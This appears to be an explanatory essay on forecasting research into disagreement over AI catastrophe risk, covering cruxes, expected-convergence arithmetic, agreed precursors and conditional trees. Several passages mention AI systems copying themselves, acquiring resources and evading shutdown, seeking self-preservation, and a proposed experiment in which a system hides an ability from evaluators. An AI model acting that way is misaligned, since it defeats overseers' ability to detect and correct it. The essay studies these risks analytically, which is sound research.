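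In the researchers' example of a nearly perfect crux, one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%. Both think it is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first puts the chance of such growth at 1% and the second at 44%. Almost all their disagreement will disappear once they see whether AI transforms growth by then. The researchers found nothing like this in the real dispute.

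### What each side would learn from

The table shows some of the most informative questions. The figures are each group's median value of information, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause human extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
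| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. It is reasonable to expect that such a change would persuade the group, but this does not identify the evidence that would persuade the people it trusts. An investigator looking for a test still has to ask those people what evidence would change their minds.

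Several popular topics had no value to the median person in either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing before developers deploy AI. But some questions scored zero because they were poor tests of a topic that mattered. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would seek the same useful things, such as resources and self-preservation, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero. One concerned participant explained that such demonstrations would not be very difficult to produce.

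The question about METR did most to bring the two sides together. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting the short and long versions. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
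| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Their disagreement is expected to shrink by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues give as 1.22 percentage points. The 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure, and weighting the two gaps directly gives a fall of about 1.0 percentage points. Either way, most of the gap would remain.

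Yael and Blake are expected to converge because METR will more likely find nothing, in which case Yael will become less worried and move toward Blake's view. If METR does find the abilities, the gap will widen, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all.

### Whose expectation counts

An expected reduction depends on the probability of each answer, and Blake and Yael disagree about that. Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise of 22%, based on the geometric mean of the two people's odds. This hides an important difference between what Blake and Yael expect.

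Suppose Maya thinks an event has a 50% chance of occurring, and would estimate the risk at 25% if it occurs and 15% if it does not. Tom gives the event a 5% chance, and would estimate the risk at 1% if it occurs and 0.05% if it does not. Their present estimates are therefore 20% and about 0.1%, a gap of 19.9 percentage points. The gap would grow to 24 points if the event occurs and shrink to 14.95 if it does not.

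- On Maya's probability, the expected gap is 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 14.95 = 19.5 points, a fall of 0.4.
- On Tom's probability, it is 0.05 × 24 + 0.95 × 14.95 = 15.4 points, a fall of 4.5.

Neither can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, so each expects the other to do the moving. Maya expects Tom's estimate to rise by 0.4 points, and Tom expects hers to fall by 4.5. If p and q are the probabilities that Maya and Tom give the event, and Maya's estimate stays above Tom's whatever happens, the expected falls are

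On Maya's probability: (p − q) × (Tom's estimate if the event occurs − his estimate if it does not)
On Tom's probability: (p − q) × (Maya's estimate if the event occurs − hers if it does not)

Both are zero when p = q. If two people agree about how likely an event is, they cannot expect its outcome to bring them closer on average. One outcome may narrow the gap between them, but the other will widen it by as much, once each change is weighted by its probability. To find evidence that will bring two people together, we therefore need an event that would change their minds and to which they assign different probabilities.

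For Blake and Yael, the expected fall is 1.8 points if calculated with his probability of the event and almost zero if calculated with hers. The published figure of 5% is a compromise between a sceptic's hope that the other side will change its mind and a concerned person's expectation that nothing will change. Reporting both sides' figures would be more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute said it was exploring a measure called "counterpart credences", which would show how far one side should expect to move if the other side is right about the probability of the event.

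The same arithmetic explains why some answers should increase disagreement. Riley, who was concerned, put the risk at 30%. Riley would lower that to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and raise it to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, while Claire thought the chance was only 1%. If Claire's probability is right, the gap between the two risk estimates should widen by 3.6 percentage points on average.

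### Agreeing on precursors in advance

Adversarial collaborators try to agree beforehand on which data would move each side towards the other's view. For AI risk, they could list precursors, each with a deadline and a test for whether it has happened, and record how each precursor would change their estimates.

Writing down these expectations in advance would prevent some reinterpretation after the fact. A camp that had written that an event would raise its estimate could not later call the event reassuring. If the camps expected an event to move their estimates in opposite directions, they could look for the assumption behind the difference before the event happened.

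A deadline also avoids a problem with defining the catastrophe. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that no finite stretch of history can establish a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because recovery could always come later. In the collaboration, one version of existential catastrophe was a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Nobody could confirm that by 2100, but people can check in 2030 whether METR has published a particular finding.

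People can agree that a finding would raise estimates of risk but disagree about how much. Nearly all participants said the METR finding would make people more worried, yet it would raise Blake's estimate by only 0.02 percentage points. Some concerned participants would find it reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could detect dangerous abilities in time. Each side should therefore record how probable the finding is under both the high-risk and the low-risk model.

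The wording of a forecasting question also has to be precise. One sceptic objected that an AI might satisfy the METR question with a "Yes, but only barely". People who think AI is dangerous may picture an alarming way of meeting the criteria, while sceptics picture a technicality, so the two sides are in effect forecasting different events. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware, because a human would need a team of engineers to do it.

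Scientists have met similar difficulties in testing theories of consciousness. Some theories need extra assumptions before they predict anything about a given experiment, according to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one test from an adversarial collaboration. Researchers who look for a test on which every theory makes a prediction may also end up with one that is peripheral to the theories' main claims. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's prediction held, which is useful even if nobody changes sides.

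The hardest case is a catastrophe that gives no warning. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, divided equally between a catastrophe that an agreed precursor would certainly precede and a sudden one that it would never precede. If there is to be no catastrophe, the precursor has a 5% chance of appearing as a false alarm. Seeing it would raise the person's estimate to 71%. Not seeing it would lower the estimate to

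0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 11.6%

All of the remaining risk comes from the sudden version, so further precursors of the same kind would not reduce it. Someone who thought any catastrophe would be sudden would have learned almost nothing and stayed at about 21%.

Agreed precursors can therefore test an account in which danger builds up visibly, but not one in which it arrives suddenly. They still put some limit on later revisions if people state in advance how much of their estimate comes from each version. Someone who gave 10% to the visible version and 10% to the sudden one cannot move the visible version's 10% to the sudden version when the deadline passes without a warning.

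Researchers can also test the reasons for expecting no warning before a catastrophe. For example, they might train a system to hide an ability they know it has, then see whether evaluators find it. If evaluators usually miss it, a sudden catastrophe becomes more plausible. If they usually find it, there is less reason to expect hidden abilities to lead to a sudden catastrophe, though a more capable system might hide its abilities better.

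### Conditional trees

Participants in the collaboration considered each crux separately. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how they would update if several surprising events happened together, so nobody can add up the effects of the best questions. The Forecasting Research Institute developed another method, conditional trees, that can represent such combinations. An expert names an event that would greatly change their estimate, assumes it has happened, and then names a later event that would change the estimate again.

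Suppose the initial risk estimate is 10%, and there is a 30% chance of an AI accident by 2030. An accident would raise the estimate to 22%, and no accident would lower it to about 5%. If an accident happens, there is a 50% chance that governments respond effectively, which would lower the estimate from 22% to 10%. A poor response would raise it to 34%. Asking only about government action would miss this, because the same laws could mean something different if no accident had prompted them.

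For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked them for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened, and turned the responses into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

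The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

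The highest score, 6.3% of the maximum, went to a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. A question about whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, scored 3.6%. The highest-scoring platform question scored 0.28%.

The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, which do not choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The scores also all come from eight people, most of them sceptical about the risk, who made difficult judgements quickly. The experts cared more about whether developers could align AI, so a different panel might have ranked the questions differently.

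More importantly, the scores measure how much people say they would change their minds, not how much they will. Forecasters may say they would change their minds a lot, then find a reason not to. They may also expect a question to be informative because they overestimate the chance of an unlikely answer. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether the forecasters update as they said they would.

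The method takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and many conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions, and perhaps using language models or crowds to generate and filter the questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the project's questions to public forecasting, which will show how likely a larger and more varied group thinks these events are. To find out whether the answers discriminate, researchers will also need to collect the same people's estimates of the risk under each possible answer before the questions resolve.
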